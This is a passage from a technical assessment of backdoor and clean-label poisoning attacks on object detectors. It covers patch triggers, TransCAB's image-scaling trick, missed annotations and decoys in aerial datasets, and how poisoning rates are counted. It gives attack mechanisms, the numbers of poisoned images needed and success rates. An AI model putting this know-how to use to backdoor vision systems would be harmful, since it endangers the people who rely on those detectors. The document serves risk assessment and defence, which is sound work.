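At test time, the researchers placed patches on parts of the image where the detector had reported nothing and counted how often a "hair dryer" box appeared around one. This happened for 91.9% to 99.1% of the patches, depending on the detector. With "toaster" and "scissors" as the target class, YOLOv3 reported false objects for 98.3% and 99.6% of the patches. Shrinking the patch to 10 pixels lowered the hair dryer rate from 99.1% to 86.0%. The generation attack succeeded more often than the disappearance attack on every detector and needed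 far fewer poisoned images, partly because it has to raise only one candidate's score, while the disappearance attack has to lower the scores of all candidates.

The attack always covers every object of the target class, so its poisoning rate is the share of images in which that class occurs. The rate of 0.16% is low because the target class, hair dryers, occurs in only about 190 of COCO's training images. For a class that occurs in a third of the images, the attacker would have to poison a third of the dataset.

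The researchers varied the poisoning rate only for disappearance attacks, so the experiments don't show what happens when only half or a tenth of the hair dryers carry the patch. The detector would then also have to learn hair dryers from their own features, and the patch would lose its advantage as the only consistent cue. Zeng and colleagues found a threshold of around 70% of the target class for basic clean-label attacks on a classifier. That threshold may not hold for detection, but it is a reason not to assume that a few patched examples would be enough.

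A detector that recognises hair dryers by the patch could get worse at recognising hair dryers without it. COCO has 80 classes, so even if average precision for hair dryers fell from 30 to zero, mAP would drop by less than 0.4 points. The measured drops of 0.1 to 0.9 points after generation poisoning are therefore consistent with either a large loss in the target class or none.

An attacker can plant both backdoors at once, so an owner who finds one can't conclude that it is the only one. Cheng and colleagues planted both and measured success rates of 98.7% for generation, triggered by the noise patch, and 92.0% for disappearance, triggered by the copyright mark.

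### New scenes and further training

The researchers also ran their COCO-trained detector, without further training, on BDD100K, a large collection of road scenes photographed from cars. The disappearance attack succeeded in 97.5% of cases and the generation attack in 91.2%. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the kind of scene in COCO.

They present this as a test on real-world images. The photographs are real, but the patches were digital, with exactly the pixels the detector had seen in training. The test included no photographs of printed patches, such as ones at an angle or in shade, so the result supports transfer to new scenes but leaves open whether the attack transfers to a physical trigger. The two percentages also lack the clean-detector control reported with the COCO results.

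Owners often fine-tune a detector that someone else has trained, meaning they continue training it on their own images. Earlier research had found fine-tuning effective against backdoors. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their poisoned detector on the PASCAL VOC training images and COCO's validation set, about 21,000 clean images in total. The generation attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the disappearance attack's success rate fell slightly but stayed above 90%.

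The losses help explain this result. None of the clean images contained the patch, so no term in the loss acted directly on the detector's response to it. For a hair-dryer backdoor, the fine-tuning images also contained almost no clean examples of the class. PASCAL VOC has no hair dryer class, and COCO's 5,000 validation images would contain about eight examples at the dataset's usual frequency. To weaken the disappearance backdoor directly, the fine-tuning set would need objects that carry the patch and are annotated with a box.

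The backdoor survived almost intact after one round of ordinary training on 21,000 images chosen without knowledge of the trigger. This doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that fine-tuning can't remove it. Still, an owner who downloads a pretrained detector can't assume that training it on clean local data will remove a backdoor.

### Why there is no misclassification attack

Cheng and colleagues make a detector miss objects and detect ones that aren't there, but they don't make it mistake one class for another. Chan and colleagues caused that error by changing the class label in an object's annotation, and an attacker who leaves correct annotations unchanged has no equivalent method.

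Suppose an attacker wants the detector to report a truck with an orange square on it as a bus. If the attacker puts the square on trucks in the training images, they are still annotated as trucks, so the detector learns to associate the square with trucks. If the square is on bare ground, the detector learns to associate it with background, and if it is on buses, with buses. Because the annotations are correct, none of these placements gives the detector an example of a truck labeled as a bus.

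Putting the square on buses at least links it to the desired class, and the attacker could hope that this link later outweighs the truck's own features. During training, however, the square has to compete with the features of real buses, as clean-label triggers do in classification.

The methods described earlier for image classifiers get around this by making calculated changes to the training pixels, which can't be done by staging a scene. According to *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), some other attacks on classifiers keep the trigger out of the training data and add it only to test images.

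Attacks on detectors are also harder because a detector can report two classes for the same object. This is a problem even for an attacker who changes the class names in the annotations. When *BadDet+* re-ran the regional misclassification attack of Chan and colleagues on COCO, three detectors reported the attacker's class for more than 99% of the triggered objects, but still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them. If a detector labels a truck as both a truck and a bus, the bus label is an error, but a search for trucks will still find the truck.

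The LiDAR experiment by Parsons and Li comes closest to a clean-label misclassification attack on a detector. With their optimised trigger, the PointPillars detector reported 83% of cyclists and 63% of pedestrians as cars, which gives the 73% average reported earlier. It missed nearly all the others.

The attack transferred poorly to a second detector, SECOND, which preserves more of a scene's vertical structure. Parsons and Li raised the share of poisoned scans from 0.5% to 10%, used a larger trigger and accepted any false car within 5 metres instead of 3. The optimised trigger then turned 47.5% of the pedestrians and cyclists into cars, while a random ball of points turned 56.5%. When they counted only cars reported with a confidence of at least 0.5, the rates were 25.5% for the optimised trigger and 8.0% for the random one.

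In camera images, Cheng and colleagues placed the generation trigger only where the detector had reported nothing, so they didn't measure what happens when the hair-dryer patch lies on a person. The detector might add a hair dryer, replace the person with one, or report only the person.

### From edited files to a staged scene

These results apply fairly directly to detector owners who train on images from outsiders. The attacker in the experiments needs to supply altered images to someone who already has, or also receives, correct annotations, and public datasets make that possible. The results are most relevant to a YOLO detector that gets several per cent of its training images from a source the owner can't vouch for.

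The method applies less directly to an attacker who can only arrange what the camera sees. The program that scattered the patches used the annotation files to locate the boxes and avoid them. Someone who stages a scene has no boxes to consult, so the cue ends up in the background only if the annotator leaves it unboxed.

An honest annotator would presumably have left a square of noise unboxed, since it matches nothing on COCO's class list, but the experiments didn't test this. Whether the disappearance mechanism is available depends on what annotators leave unboxed in practice.

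The patches were also pixel-for-pixel identical in every image, whereas a physical object's appearance changes with the light, viewing angle, distance and camera. This variation probably makes the association harder to learn, but the experiments tested it only by mixing the patch half and half with the image. The mechanism doesn't strictly need identical pixels, since detectors learn to recognise both trucks and background from varied photographs. Variation would probably weaken the backdoor or require more examples, but an assessor can't estimate the size of either effect from the COCO results.

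The patches were scattered at random across thousands of unrelated images, on all kinds of background, so the patch was the only thing those regions had in common. This helped the attack, but a staged scene may not reproduce it. If a cue appears at only one site, the detector can learn to associate the empty annotation with the ground there as easily as with the cue. The cue might then not lower the detector's confidence elsewhere. The experiments don't test this case, so an owner shouldn't rely on it for protection.

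The generation attack fits a staged scene better in one respect, because it needs a correct box around a real object, which an honest annotator draws anyway. It fits worse in another, because in the experiments the patch was on every training example of the class, and few people outside the owner's organisation could reach them all.

Rare classes are the exception. An owner may have only a couple of hundred examples of an unusual vehicle or vessel, and most of them may come from one or two places that someone else controls. Poisoned images would then be a negligible share of all images, but their share of the class could approach what Cheng and colleagues tested. An assessor should therefore count how many training examples of each class come from each site.

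## Boxes drawn by the defender: missed, disguised and switched objects

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people drew the boxes before anyone added a patch. When an attacker stages a scene, the owner's annotators decide what to box after seeing it. Although they work in good faith, the detector can still learn something false from their boxes.

Boxes drawn by the defender can mistrain a detector in three ways. An annotator may miss a real object, which the training program then treats as background. An annotator may box a decoy, such as a dummy truck, which gives the detector a false example of a truck. Or the image that a person checks may differ from the one the model trains on. Someone who stages scenes could try to cause a missed object or a boxed decoy, but switching the image requires access to the file.

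### The rules that annotators follow

The papers on DOTA and xView, two large public collections of overhead images, describe their annotation rules in detail. For *DOTA*, Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017) had experts in aerial image interpretation choose 15 classes, such as plane, ship and small vehicle, by how common the objects are and how useful it is to find them. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes the enlarged DOTA-v2.0, which has about 1.8 million boxes. For *xView*, Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) annotated about a million objects in satellite images where each pixel spans 0.3 metres of ground. For *iSAID*, Zamir, Arora and colleagues (2019) annotated the 2,806 images of the first DOTA again from scratch, tracing each object's outline.

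| Dataset | Classes | Small objects | Hidden or doubtful objects | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 15, later 18 | Unboxed below about 10 pixels in v1.0, boxed from v1.5 | Boxed, with a flag for "difficult" | Senior volunteers and the researchers review the first boxes and return poor work |
| iSAID | 15 | Annotated down to an area of about 10 pixels | Annotators refer unclear cases to supervisors | Self-check, peer review, samples by supervisors and experts, search for statistical outliers |
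| xView | 60 | Objects from about 3 metres, or 10 pixels | Skipped if less than about 20% is visible; general class if the exact one is unclear | Peer review, supervisors, comparison with expert annotations |

The "difficult" flag comes from the *DOTA* website, which describes the format of the annotation files.

Some of these rules leave many real objects unboxed on purpose. When DOTA's makers began to box objects under 10 pixels, the count of small vehicles in the same images rose from 48,891 to 242,276. A detector trained on the earlier version was therefore trained to treat about four in five of these vehicles as background. One of DOTA's satellites has a ground sample distance of 0.81 metres, at which a 4.5-metre car is less than six pixels long, so under the old rule an annotator could correctly leave every car in such an image unboxed.

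Other objects go unboxed by accident. Annotators have labelled those 2,806 images three times, marking 188,282 objects for DOTA-v1.0, 402,089 for v1.5 and 655,451 for iSAID. The different rules for small objects explain part of the gap, but Zamir and colleagues also report missing, wrong and inaccurate annotations in the original. Ding and colleagues consider the share of missed objects in v2.0 small enough to ignore, but give no figure for it. AI-TOD, a collection of 28,036 aerial images, had 700,621 annotated objects averaging 12.8 pixels across, according to *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025). The revised version has 7% more, 752,745 according to *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026).

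Quality control limits errors but doesn't remove them. To check a batch of xView annotations, experts labelled six tiles of one square kilometre each. The batch passed if it contained at least 95% of the experts' objects and at least 75% of its boxes matched theirs. For every 10,000 objects that the experts found, a passing batch could therefore miss 500 and contain about 3,170 boxes that matched nothing. The dataset covers more than 1,400 square kilometres and went through this check in four batches, so the experts' tiles were probably less than 2% of the total. This check measures general carelessness well but will usually miss a problem confined to one site, such as a staged scene.

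Later users of xView did find errors. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) reports many mislabelled and missed objects, and *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) mentions ships without the ship class label and car parks that were only sometimes labelled as vehicle lots. More expertise would help only up to a point. According to *On Creating Benchmark Dataset for Aerial Image Interpretation* (2020), even experts struggle to interpret complex overhead images and can disagree about them.

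### What a missed object teaches

A truck that carries the cue but is missed by annotators could be more useful to an attacker than a cue on bare ground, because it gives the detector an example of a truck and the cue together with no box. Luo and colleagues produced thousands of such examples by shrinking the boxes of marked objects to zero. An attacker who stages a scene would instead need the annotators to overlook the trucks.

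How much the detector learns depends on how consistently they do so. Take a group of regions that look alike to the detector, and let *q* be the share that annotators boxed. If the detector gives all of them the confidence *p*, the average log loss, a common choice for this part of training, is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this loss is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *q*/*p*, which is zero when *p* = *q*. Training therefore moves the confidence *p* towards *q*, the share of the group that has boxes.

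Suppose a dataset shows 10,000 trucks, 100 of which have an orange square on the roof. Annotators miss 60 of these 100 and 5% of the others, or 5.6% of all trucks, which would look like ordinary carelessness. If the detector learns to tell the two groups apart, its confidence will be near 0.40 for trucks with the square and 0.95 for the rest. An owner who keeps every detection above 0.25 would still see the marked trucks. To hide them, the attacker would need annotators to miss more than three-quarters of them. If the detector gives background less weight, as the original YOLO does, annotators would have to miss an even larger share.

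It is hard to get honest annotators to miss marked objects. An orange square that a detector can learn to recognise is also likely to catch an annotator's eye, and every marked truck that gets a box works against the attacker. Annotators usually miss objects because they are tiny, partly covered or lost in a crowd. A detector trained on those misses may learn to ignore tiny or covered trucks, which is a weakness but not a backdoor that the attacker can switch on with a separate cue.

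Annotation rules exclude objects more consistently than human error does. Under xView's 20% rule, every annotator should skip a truck that is almost entirely under a cover, so *q* is close to zero for such trucks. The detector then learns to treat the cover as background, much as it would if the cover lay on empty ground. Whether a cover that hides only part of a truck would later suppress its detection is untested, as is the effect of cues on top of objects generally. An assessor can at least read the owner's annotation rules and list the objects they exclude.

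### What ordinary label errors do to detectors

Researchers have often measured how missing and wrong boxes affect detectors, but they have studied them as label errors, not as attacks. They usually take a well-annotated dataset, corrupt its annotations at random and train a detector on the result.

The most relevant test for overhead images comes from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*. They used the revised AI-TOD and a detector of the anchor-free kind, and introduced one type of error at a time:

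| Error introduced | How they made it | Effect on mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | Turned randomly chosen objects into background | Less than 2 points lost as errors rose to 60% |
| Extra boxes | Drew random boxes at random places, with random classes | Less than 2 points lost as errors rose to 60% |
| Wrong classes | Gave randomly chosen objects another class | Significant drop |
| Misplaced boxes | Moved and resized every box by up to a set share of its size | Nearly halved at a setting of 30% |

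Misplaced boxes do so much damage partly because the objects are so small. For an object 13 pixels wide, 30% of its width is about four pixels. If an annotator draws a 13-pixel square box four pixels too far right and four too low, its IoU with the correct box is only 0.32. The same shift on a 150-pixel square box leaves an IoU of 0.90. *FMG-Det* (2025) also reports that detectors get significantly worse when boxes fit badly.

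Other experiments with missing boxes found larger effects than Zhu and colleagues did. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020) describes RetinaNet detectors trained on PASCAL VOC with one box, half the boxes, or all but one box removed from each image. Accuracy dropped significantly as more boxes were removed. In *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) trace the problem to the standard loss, which assumes that every unboxed region is background. They propose a loss that treats these regions as unknown, and it did better than the standard loss on VOC and COCO with varying numbers of boxes missing.

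Missing boxes can also do harm that doesn't show up in mAP. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) trained Faster R-CNN after removing 30% of the boxes in each VOC class. The mAP was still good at a low reporting threshold, but the confidence scores had changed, so the paper advises setting a new threshold for each class. The detector hadn't memorised the unboxed objects as background. The paper argues that this would have limited its mAP on the training images to about 70%, but it was 84%.

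The simple model of *p* and *q* explains this pattern. When annotators miss 30% of objects at random, missed and boxed objects look alike, so the detector's confidence in all of them drifts towards 0.7. The ranking stays the same, so mAP barely changes, but the detector would miss many objects at a fixed threshold of 0.8.

These experiments don't show that a detector is safe from staged scenes. Their errors are spread evenly over objects that have nothing else in common, so the detector has no cue to associate with them. A backdoor needs a small number of errors that all occur with the same visible feature. A detector that can tolerate 60% random omissions can still learn from a much smaller set of omissions that share such a feature.

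Real annotation errors aren't entirely random either. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs and found that missing boxes were by far the most common error. In COCO's 5,000 validation images, they counted 16,219 missing boxes and 254 wrong classes. Only 2,685 of the missing boxes were for objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, so most of the missed objects were small or doubtful. Most objects in overhead images are small. In the revised AI-TOD dataset, 86% are smaller than 16 pixels.

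Correcting the boxes can greatly improve a detector's measured accuracy. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) revised the annotations of 33,771 low-altitude images used to detect surface landmines. They found missing, false and misplaced boxes, and inconsistent labelling over time. After the revision, YOLOv8's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose by 14.6 to 19.6 points on test images similar to the training images. They also revised the test annotations, so part of this gain may come from fairer scoring rather than better training.

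### Decoys boxed as the real thing

If someone parks a dummy truck in a yard, an annotator who sees only the image will draw a box around it and label it "truck". A dummy that looks exactly like a real truck in the image does little harm in training, because the detector learns only from pixels. Dummies do more harm when they share a feature that real trucks lack, such as an unusual colour or a marking, because the detector may learn to treat that feature as evidence of a truck.

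An attacker with decoys could attempt the generation attack without reaching real trucks, because decoys add examples to the class instead of marking existing ones. However, the detector would still learn from the real examples to recognise trucks without the feature. If the owner has 200 real examples of a class, 100 decoys make up a third of the total. To reach the 70% that basic clean-label attacks needed on a classifier, the attacker would need about 470 decoys, so a few seem unlikely to plant a backdoor in a common class.

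A dummy that fools a trained annotator will probably fool the detector too, without any poisoning. Poisoning would help the attacker only if the shared feature alone, on an object that looks nothing like a truck, later made the detector report one. An owner worried about dummies should first consider dummies that simply deceive the detector in use, since that needs no access to the training data.

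The annotator might instead recognise the dummy, perhaps from local knowledge, and correctly leave it unboxed. The dummy then becomes a background region that looks very much like a truck, and it has a strong effect on training, like the unboxed trailer in the worked example. If the dummies share a marking, the detector may learn to associate the marking with background even on something that looks like a truck, which is closer to a disappearance attack. The attacker can therefore benefit whether or not the annotator boxes the dummy. If annotators are inconsistent, what the detector learns again depends on the share of dummies they box.

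The published checks are poorly suited to finding decoys. xView's experts compared annotators' boxes with their own, but both worked from the same image, so a convincing dummy would count as a correct box. Asking more people doesn't help if they all see the same pixels. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on each object, which is a good way to measure doubt, but annotators would not doubt a convincing dummy. The study also found that annotators are sometimes more likely to accept a class if someone has already proposed it. The effect was clear for VOC and COCO's kitchen objects, and weak or absent for KITTI's street scenes. Software that suggests labels could therefore lead annotators to confirm a wrong one.

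Xia and colleagues point out that an image's resolution gives the real size of each object, and that an object far from the usual size of its class may be mislabelled. A size check could expose a dummy built to the wrong scale, but not a life-size one.

In a parallel case, landmine researchers deliberately train detectors on imitations, because real minefields are dangerous and hard to photograph. They use inert mines, replicas and 3D-printed copies. The images that Lekhak and colleagues revised show realistic surrogates of two mine types, which annotators box under the real mines' names. The best detector reached an mAP of 0.908 on images similar to the training images. On images from another country, where the setting and the targets' appearance differed, the best result was 0.799. Detectors can evidently learn a class from imitations. But the test images also show surrogates, so these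 scores don't show how well the detectors would find real mines, or whether they learned some feature that only the surrogates have.

Zhu and colleagues' result for extra boxes can't be used to predict the effect of decoys. They drew their extra boxes at random places, so the boxes mostly contained ordinary ground and had no common feature, whereas boxes around similar dummies would have one. In xView's overhead images, a car 4.5 metres long is only about 15 pixels long, so an annotator has few details by which to recognise a dummy, but there is also little room for a distinctive marking that a detector could learn.

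### TransCAB: the image changes after the check

The attack in *TransCAB* exploits the step in which most training programs shrink each image to a fixed input size, such as 416 by 416 pixels. Simple shrinking methods compute each new pixel from only a few of the original ones. An attacker can change just those few, so that the full-size image looks almost unchanged while the small copy shows a different picture. The change is easier to hide in a larger original. *TransCAB* reports that traces of the hidden picture were faintly visible when the original was three times as wide as the copy, and harder to see at five times.

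The trigger was a shop-bought blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. The researchers photographed people wearing it, used editing software to remove the wearer from a copy of each photograph, and hid the original inside the edited copy. An inspector sees a scene without the wearer, in which every visible object has a correct box. When the training program shrinks the file, the wearer reappears without a box, so training treats the wearer as background. For the misclassification attack, the full-size picture shows a dining table where the wearer stood, with a correct "dining table" box, so the shrunken picture has that label on a person.

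The attacker must supply image files and know the detector's input size and shrinking method. The researchers argue that these requirements are realistic because owners often keep the default settings and the files could arrive through a contractor, a volunteer, the web or an insider.

The researchers trained detectors on 14,041 images from PASCAL VOC, then tested them on 16 videos (10,798 frames) of people wearing the T-shirt in six types of scene. With only 20 poisoned images, or 0.14% of the training set, YOLOv4 missed the wearer in most frames. Its mAP on ordinary images was almost the same as that of a clean detector.

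The result depended heavily on which 20 images they used. They drew ten random sets of 20 and trained a detector on each. One set gave an ASR of 58.99% and another 94.26%; they don't list the other eight. In the weaker set, one of the six types of scene was missing, and more of the wearers had their backs to the camera, which hid the bear. The researchers concluded that poisoned images work best when most show the wearer from the front and the images are spread evenly over the scenes. The evidence for an even spread is weak, because seven of the 20 images in the stronger set came from one scene.

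They then report three sets chosen by these criteria, with average success rates of 89.95%, 94.26% and 90.83%. The best random set also had a rate of 94.26%, so the criteria may have been tested on only two new sets. Within the three sets, the rate for single videos ranged from 51.93% to 100%. The results don't include how often a clean detector missed the same people.

The same 20 images worked on YOLOv3, a close relative of YOLOv4, with an ASR of 86.41%. They did much worse on CenterNet, an anchor-free detector. Poisoned images made for an input size of 512 by 512 had an ASR of 95.19% on YOLOv4 but 36.08% on CenterNet. CenterNet was still vulnerable when 0.2% of the training images were poisoned (about 28 images), with an ASR of 74.20% for a random set and 83.61% for a chosen one. With 0.5% poisoned (about 70 images), the ASR reached 98.34%. The sets made for CenterNet also worked on YOLOv4,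 with ASRs of 98% to 99%.

The misclassification attack followed a different pattern. Faster R-CNN classified the wearer as a dining table in about 93% of cases after training with 20 poisoned images. YOLOv4 needed more poisoned images to reach 80%, and CenterNet remained below 80% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The researchers attribute Faster R-CNN's greater vulnerability to its more even balance of object and background regions in training.

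The researchers also tried a simpler method for the disappearance attack, using a random VOC image unrelated to the hidden one as the full-size picture. Its boxes were correct for the visible picture, but in the small copy they usually fitted neither the wearer nor anyone else. With 0.35% and 3.4% of the images poisoned, the detector missed the wearer about as often as before, and mAP fell by only 1 to 2 points. But when the wearer was in view, other people and even bicycles also went undetected. The detector had apparently learned to associate the shirt with an empty scene, not just with an undetected wearer. For the misclassification attack, this method lowered mAP by about 3% and almost never produced the intended error, because the wearer would have no "dining table" box.

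The researchers tested an existing set of three methods for spotting images altered in this way, using 34 poisoned and 34 clean images. One method shrinks an image, enlarges it again and looks for differences. At its best setting, it missed 38.2% of the poisoned images and rejected 17.6% of the clean ones. A filtering method missed all the poisoned images. The third method, which looks for unusual patterns in the image's frequencies, missed 29.4% of the poisoned images but rejected 55.9% of the clean ones. The hidden picture differs from the visible one only where the wearer stands, so these methods have little to detect.

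Prevention is easier than detection. The owner can use a safer shrinking method or choose an unusual input size. An unusual size helps because an attacker can prepare separate images for each common size, about 60 in all for YOLOv4's three, but can't cover every possible size. The owner can also shrink each image in two steps, first to a random intermediate size whose width and height aren't whole multiples of the final ones, and then to the input size. The researchers say this disrupted the attack in their experiments, but they give no figures.

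The attack needs exact pixel values in the stored file, so someone who can only stage a scene cannot carry it out. Satellite images also usually go through further processing before anyone annotates them, which can change those values. Lam and colleagues' images, for example, had been corrected for terrain and atmosphere and sharpened with data from another sensor. Owners often cut large overhead images into tiles, which keeps the original pixels, instead of shrinking them. Ding and colleagues, for instance, used tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The attack is still a risk for an owner who accepts image files from outsiders and shrinks them.

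The experiment nevertheless shows that consistently missed objects can teach a detector to ignore similar ones. The detector trained on photographs of real people in a real T-shirt, with no boxes around them. Training would have worked the same way if annotators had simply overlooked these people. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that the original annotators of VOC 2012, which was part of the training data, missed 18.6% of the visible objects. The detector could still find people despite those omissions, but 20 poisoned images were enough to hide people in one particular shirt.

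Twenty staged photographs might not be enough. An annotator who missed a fifth of the wearers would still box 16 out of 20, and those boxes would teach the detector to recognize people in the shirt. People in plain view in an ordinary photograph are also much easier to notice than vehicles a dozen pixels long.

### Whether this still counts as clean-label

With a missed object or a decoy, as with *TransCAB*, nobody falsifies a box. Whether the poisoning is clean-label depends on what the boxes have to match.

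An attack that causes an object to be missed during annotation can be considered clean-label, because the attacker changed no annotation and every existing box has the right position and class. If the owner's rules exclude the object because it is too small or almost completely hidden, leaving it without a box is also correct. Under Cheng and colleagues' definition, however, the attack is not clean-label, because the annotations should cover the whole image and a visible truck without a box is an error. A reviewer who looked again could find the truck and add the box.

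The case for counting a boxed decoy as clean-label poisoning is stronger. The annotator saw something that looked like a truck and boxed it accurately, and a reviewer with the same image would agree. The case against is that clean-label poisoning requires labels that are true of the actual object, and the label "truck" is false whatever the image looks like. On that view, an annotator deceived by a decoy has produced a wrong label, just as one who mistyped the class has.

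Which check could reveal the problem matters more for judging exposure. A second look at the same image can find a missed truck. Viewing the image at its training size can reveal a switched picture. A good decoy passes both checks, so the owner would need other evidence about the site, such as images from another date or sensor, or a visit.

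## Many objects in one image: counting the poison and its side effects

Whether missed trucks or boxed decoys change a detector depends partly on how common they are in the training data. Papers report this as a poisoning rate, which for an image classifier is the share of images that contain poison.

A detector learns from every object and background region in an image, and 100 poisoned images could contain 100 marked objects or 10,000. *AnywhereDoor* (2024) describes an attack that lets one backdoor produce several effects. It argues that planting one trigger for each effect is not enough in detection, partly because the number of objects varies from image to image.

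### Counting by image, object and region

The image rate is the share of training images that contain the cue. The object rate is the share of annotated objects that carry it, either among all objects or within one class. The region rate is the share of candidate regions that contain it.

Suppose an owner has 2,000 tiles cut from aerial images. The tiles contain 20,000 boxed objects, of which 1,000 are trucks. One tile shows a depot with 200 trucks, and 40 of them have an orange square on the roof. The detector divides each tile into a 40 by 40 grid, which makes 3.2 million cells in the whole set, and each orange square falls in a different cell.

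| Way of counting | Calculation | Squares on 40 truck roofs | Same squares on bare ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | 1 of 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Per object | 40 of 20,000 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Per truck | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 0% |
| Per region | 40 of 3,200,000 | 0.00125% | 0.00125% |

For the squares on the roofs, the largest figure is 3,200 times the smallest. The share of trucks that carry the square matters to an attacker who wants it to mean "truck". If the square is meant to signal "nothing here", the attacker can put it on bare ground, and the object rate is zero however many squares there are.

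The region rate understates the poison's strength because most other regions are easy background that contributes little to the loss. In the earlier worked example, the unboxed trailer was only 1 of 98 predictions but accounted for 45% of the objectness loss.

Papers measure the poisoning rate in different units. According to *BadDet+*, which re-ran several attacks side by side, the rate for Chan and colleagues' attacks is the share of images that carry the trigger, on one object each. Luo and colleagues count objects, so several in one image may carry the trigger. Cheng and colleagues count images but put several patches in each. Another attack, Morph, pastes extra objects into empty squares of a grid, and its rate is the probability that an empty square receives one. *BadDet+* gives Luo and colleagues' original rate as 25%, but their own paper gives 5%.

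A rate of 100% doesn't always mean that every object carries the trigger. In most of the *BadDet+* tests, the trigger's side was a tenth of the object's shortest side, and the researchers discarded triggers smaller than 4 pixels, so objects less than 40 pixels across never carried one. In the revised AI-TOD collection of aerial images, 86% of objects are smaller than 16 pixels, so a rate of "100%" under this rule would cover at most 14% of the objects.

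### How much one site can contribute

An assessor can estimate a site's share of the training images by multiplying the number of satellite passes by the number of tiles that show the site on each pass, then dividing by the size of the training set. Suppose the owner uses satellite images of a site from 15 dates and cuts them into tiles that overlap by half in both directions. Each point away from an image's edge appears in 4 tiles per image, so one cue on the ground appears in 60 tiles.

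| What the assessor counts | Share of a 20,000-tile training set | Share of a 1,500-tile fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 tiles | 0.3% | 4% |
| Each of the 15 passes once | 0.075% | 1% |
| 20 tiles, if the cue was present on only 5 passes | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A share of 0.3% is about twice the 0.14% that *TransCAB* needed to hide people in a particular shirt, but a third of the 0.9% at which *CIS-BA*'s success levelled off. It is also below the lowest rate Cheng and colleagues tested for making objects disappear. Their attack hid less than half of the patched objects at a rate of 1% and more than 90% at 5%, and a share of 4% lies between these rates. By this count, a single site is a much greater concern in a small fine-tuning set than in a large general one.

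The comparison is rough, mainly because the 60 tiles aren't independent examples. The four tiles from one pass contain the same pixels, and all 15 passes show the same piece of ground. In the COCO experiments, a 5% rate meant about 5,900 unrelated images, roughly a hundred times as many as the site supplies. If the number of examples matters more than their share, the 60 tiles are far less dangerous than you would expect from their 4% share.

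The published attackers also had more control than someone who stages a scene. As in fine-tuning, *CIS-BA* started from pretrained detectors and trained them for only 10 or 15 passes through the data, but it used all of COCO rather than 1,500 tiles.

The estimate can be lower if the owner discards tiles without boxes, because this also removes a cue on open ground when nothing nearby has a box. It can be higher if one organisation controls 20 such sites, since it could supply 1,200 tiles, or 6% of the 20,000, with a different background at each site.

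Poison can make up a much larger share of a class than of the images. Suppose the site is a small harbour with ten workboats of an unusual type, all carrying the same marking and all visible in each of the 60 tiles. The owner then has 600 annotated examples. If the rest of the training set contains 1,000 examples of the class, the marked boats make up 37.5% of the class, although their tiles are only 0.3% of the images.

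### How detectors sample background and objects

The effect of these examples also depends on how often training uses them. One-stage detectors usually calculate the loss over all or nearly all background regions, sometimes giving them a lower weight. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN draw a small sample of regions, in which objects make up a much larger share.

The earlier Faster R-CNN example had ten anchors that matched objects and about 6,000 background anchors. If training used every anchor, the ten would make up 0.17% of the examples. In a sample of 256 anchors, they make up 3.9%, a share 23 times as large. Suppose a cue on bare ground falls within 20 of the background anchors. On average, fewer than one of the 20 contributes to the loss per pass, and on about 43% of passes none does.

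Sampling thins out all the background equally, so it weakens the cue relative to boxed objects but not relative to other empty ground.

*TransCAB* uses this difference to explain its results. An unboxed person counts as background, which gives one-stage detectors many chances to learn to ignore the shirt. A person boxed under the wrong class can appear only among the much rarer object examples, which carry more weight in Faster R-CNN. If this explanation is right, poisoning should cause disappearance more easily in one-stage detectors and misclassification more easily in two-stage ones.

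The misclassification results in *TransCAB* fit this explanation, but its disappearance tests cover only one-stage detectors, so they don't show whether Faster R-CNN would have been harder to attack. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support that part of the explanation, since their disappearance attack succeeded more often on YOLOv3 with 10% of the images poisoned than on Faster R-CNN with all images poisoned.

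The results in *CIS-BA* don't fit this pattern. It tested two one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, in six videos under varied conditions. On average, misclassification succeeded in 99.7% of frames on YOLOv3 and 99.2% on YOLOv8, and disappearance in 99.7% and 98.8%. When the attack targeted two objects at once on YOLOv3, it misclassified both in 99.99% of frames and hid both in 95.4%. Disappearance was therefore slightly harder than misclassification on a one-stage detector, perhaps because the attack has to suppress several candidate boxes for each object. However, the poisoning rate in *CIS-BA* was 1.5%, about ten times the 0.14% in *TransCAB*, and a difference that is clear with very little poison could vanish with more.

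*BadDet+* gives conflicting evidence on whether two-stage detectors resist disappearance attacks better. It trained FCOS, an anchor-free one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on images in which objects had been marked and their boxes deleted. On COCO, FCOS missed 35% of the marked objects and Faster R-CNN missed 40%. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, FCOS missed 59% and Faster R-CNN missed 4%. The two-stage detector resisted much better there, but the explanation should have held on COCO too. It had no clear advantage against misclassification on either dataset, since every detector gave the attacker's class to more than 90% of marked objects when the trigger was in a fixed position.

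*BadDet+* suggests a different cause, the rule that matches predictions to annotated objects. It groups YOLO with DINO, a transformer detector descended from DETR, because it describes both as matching each object to a single prediction, while Faster R-CNN and FCOS may match an object to several. With a single match, the loss for a wrongly labelled object falls on one prediction, which encourages the detector to drop the true class.

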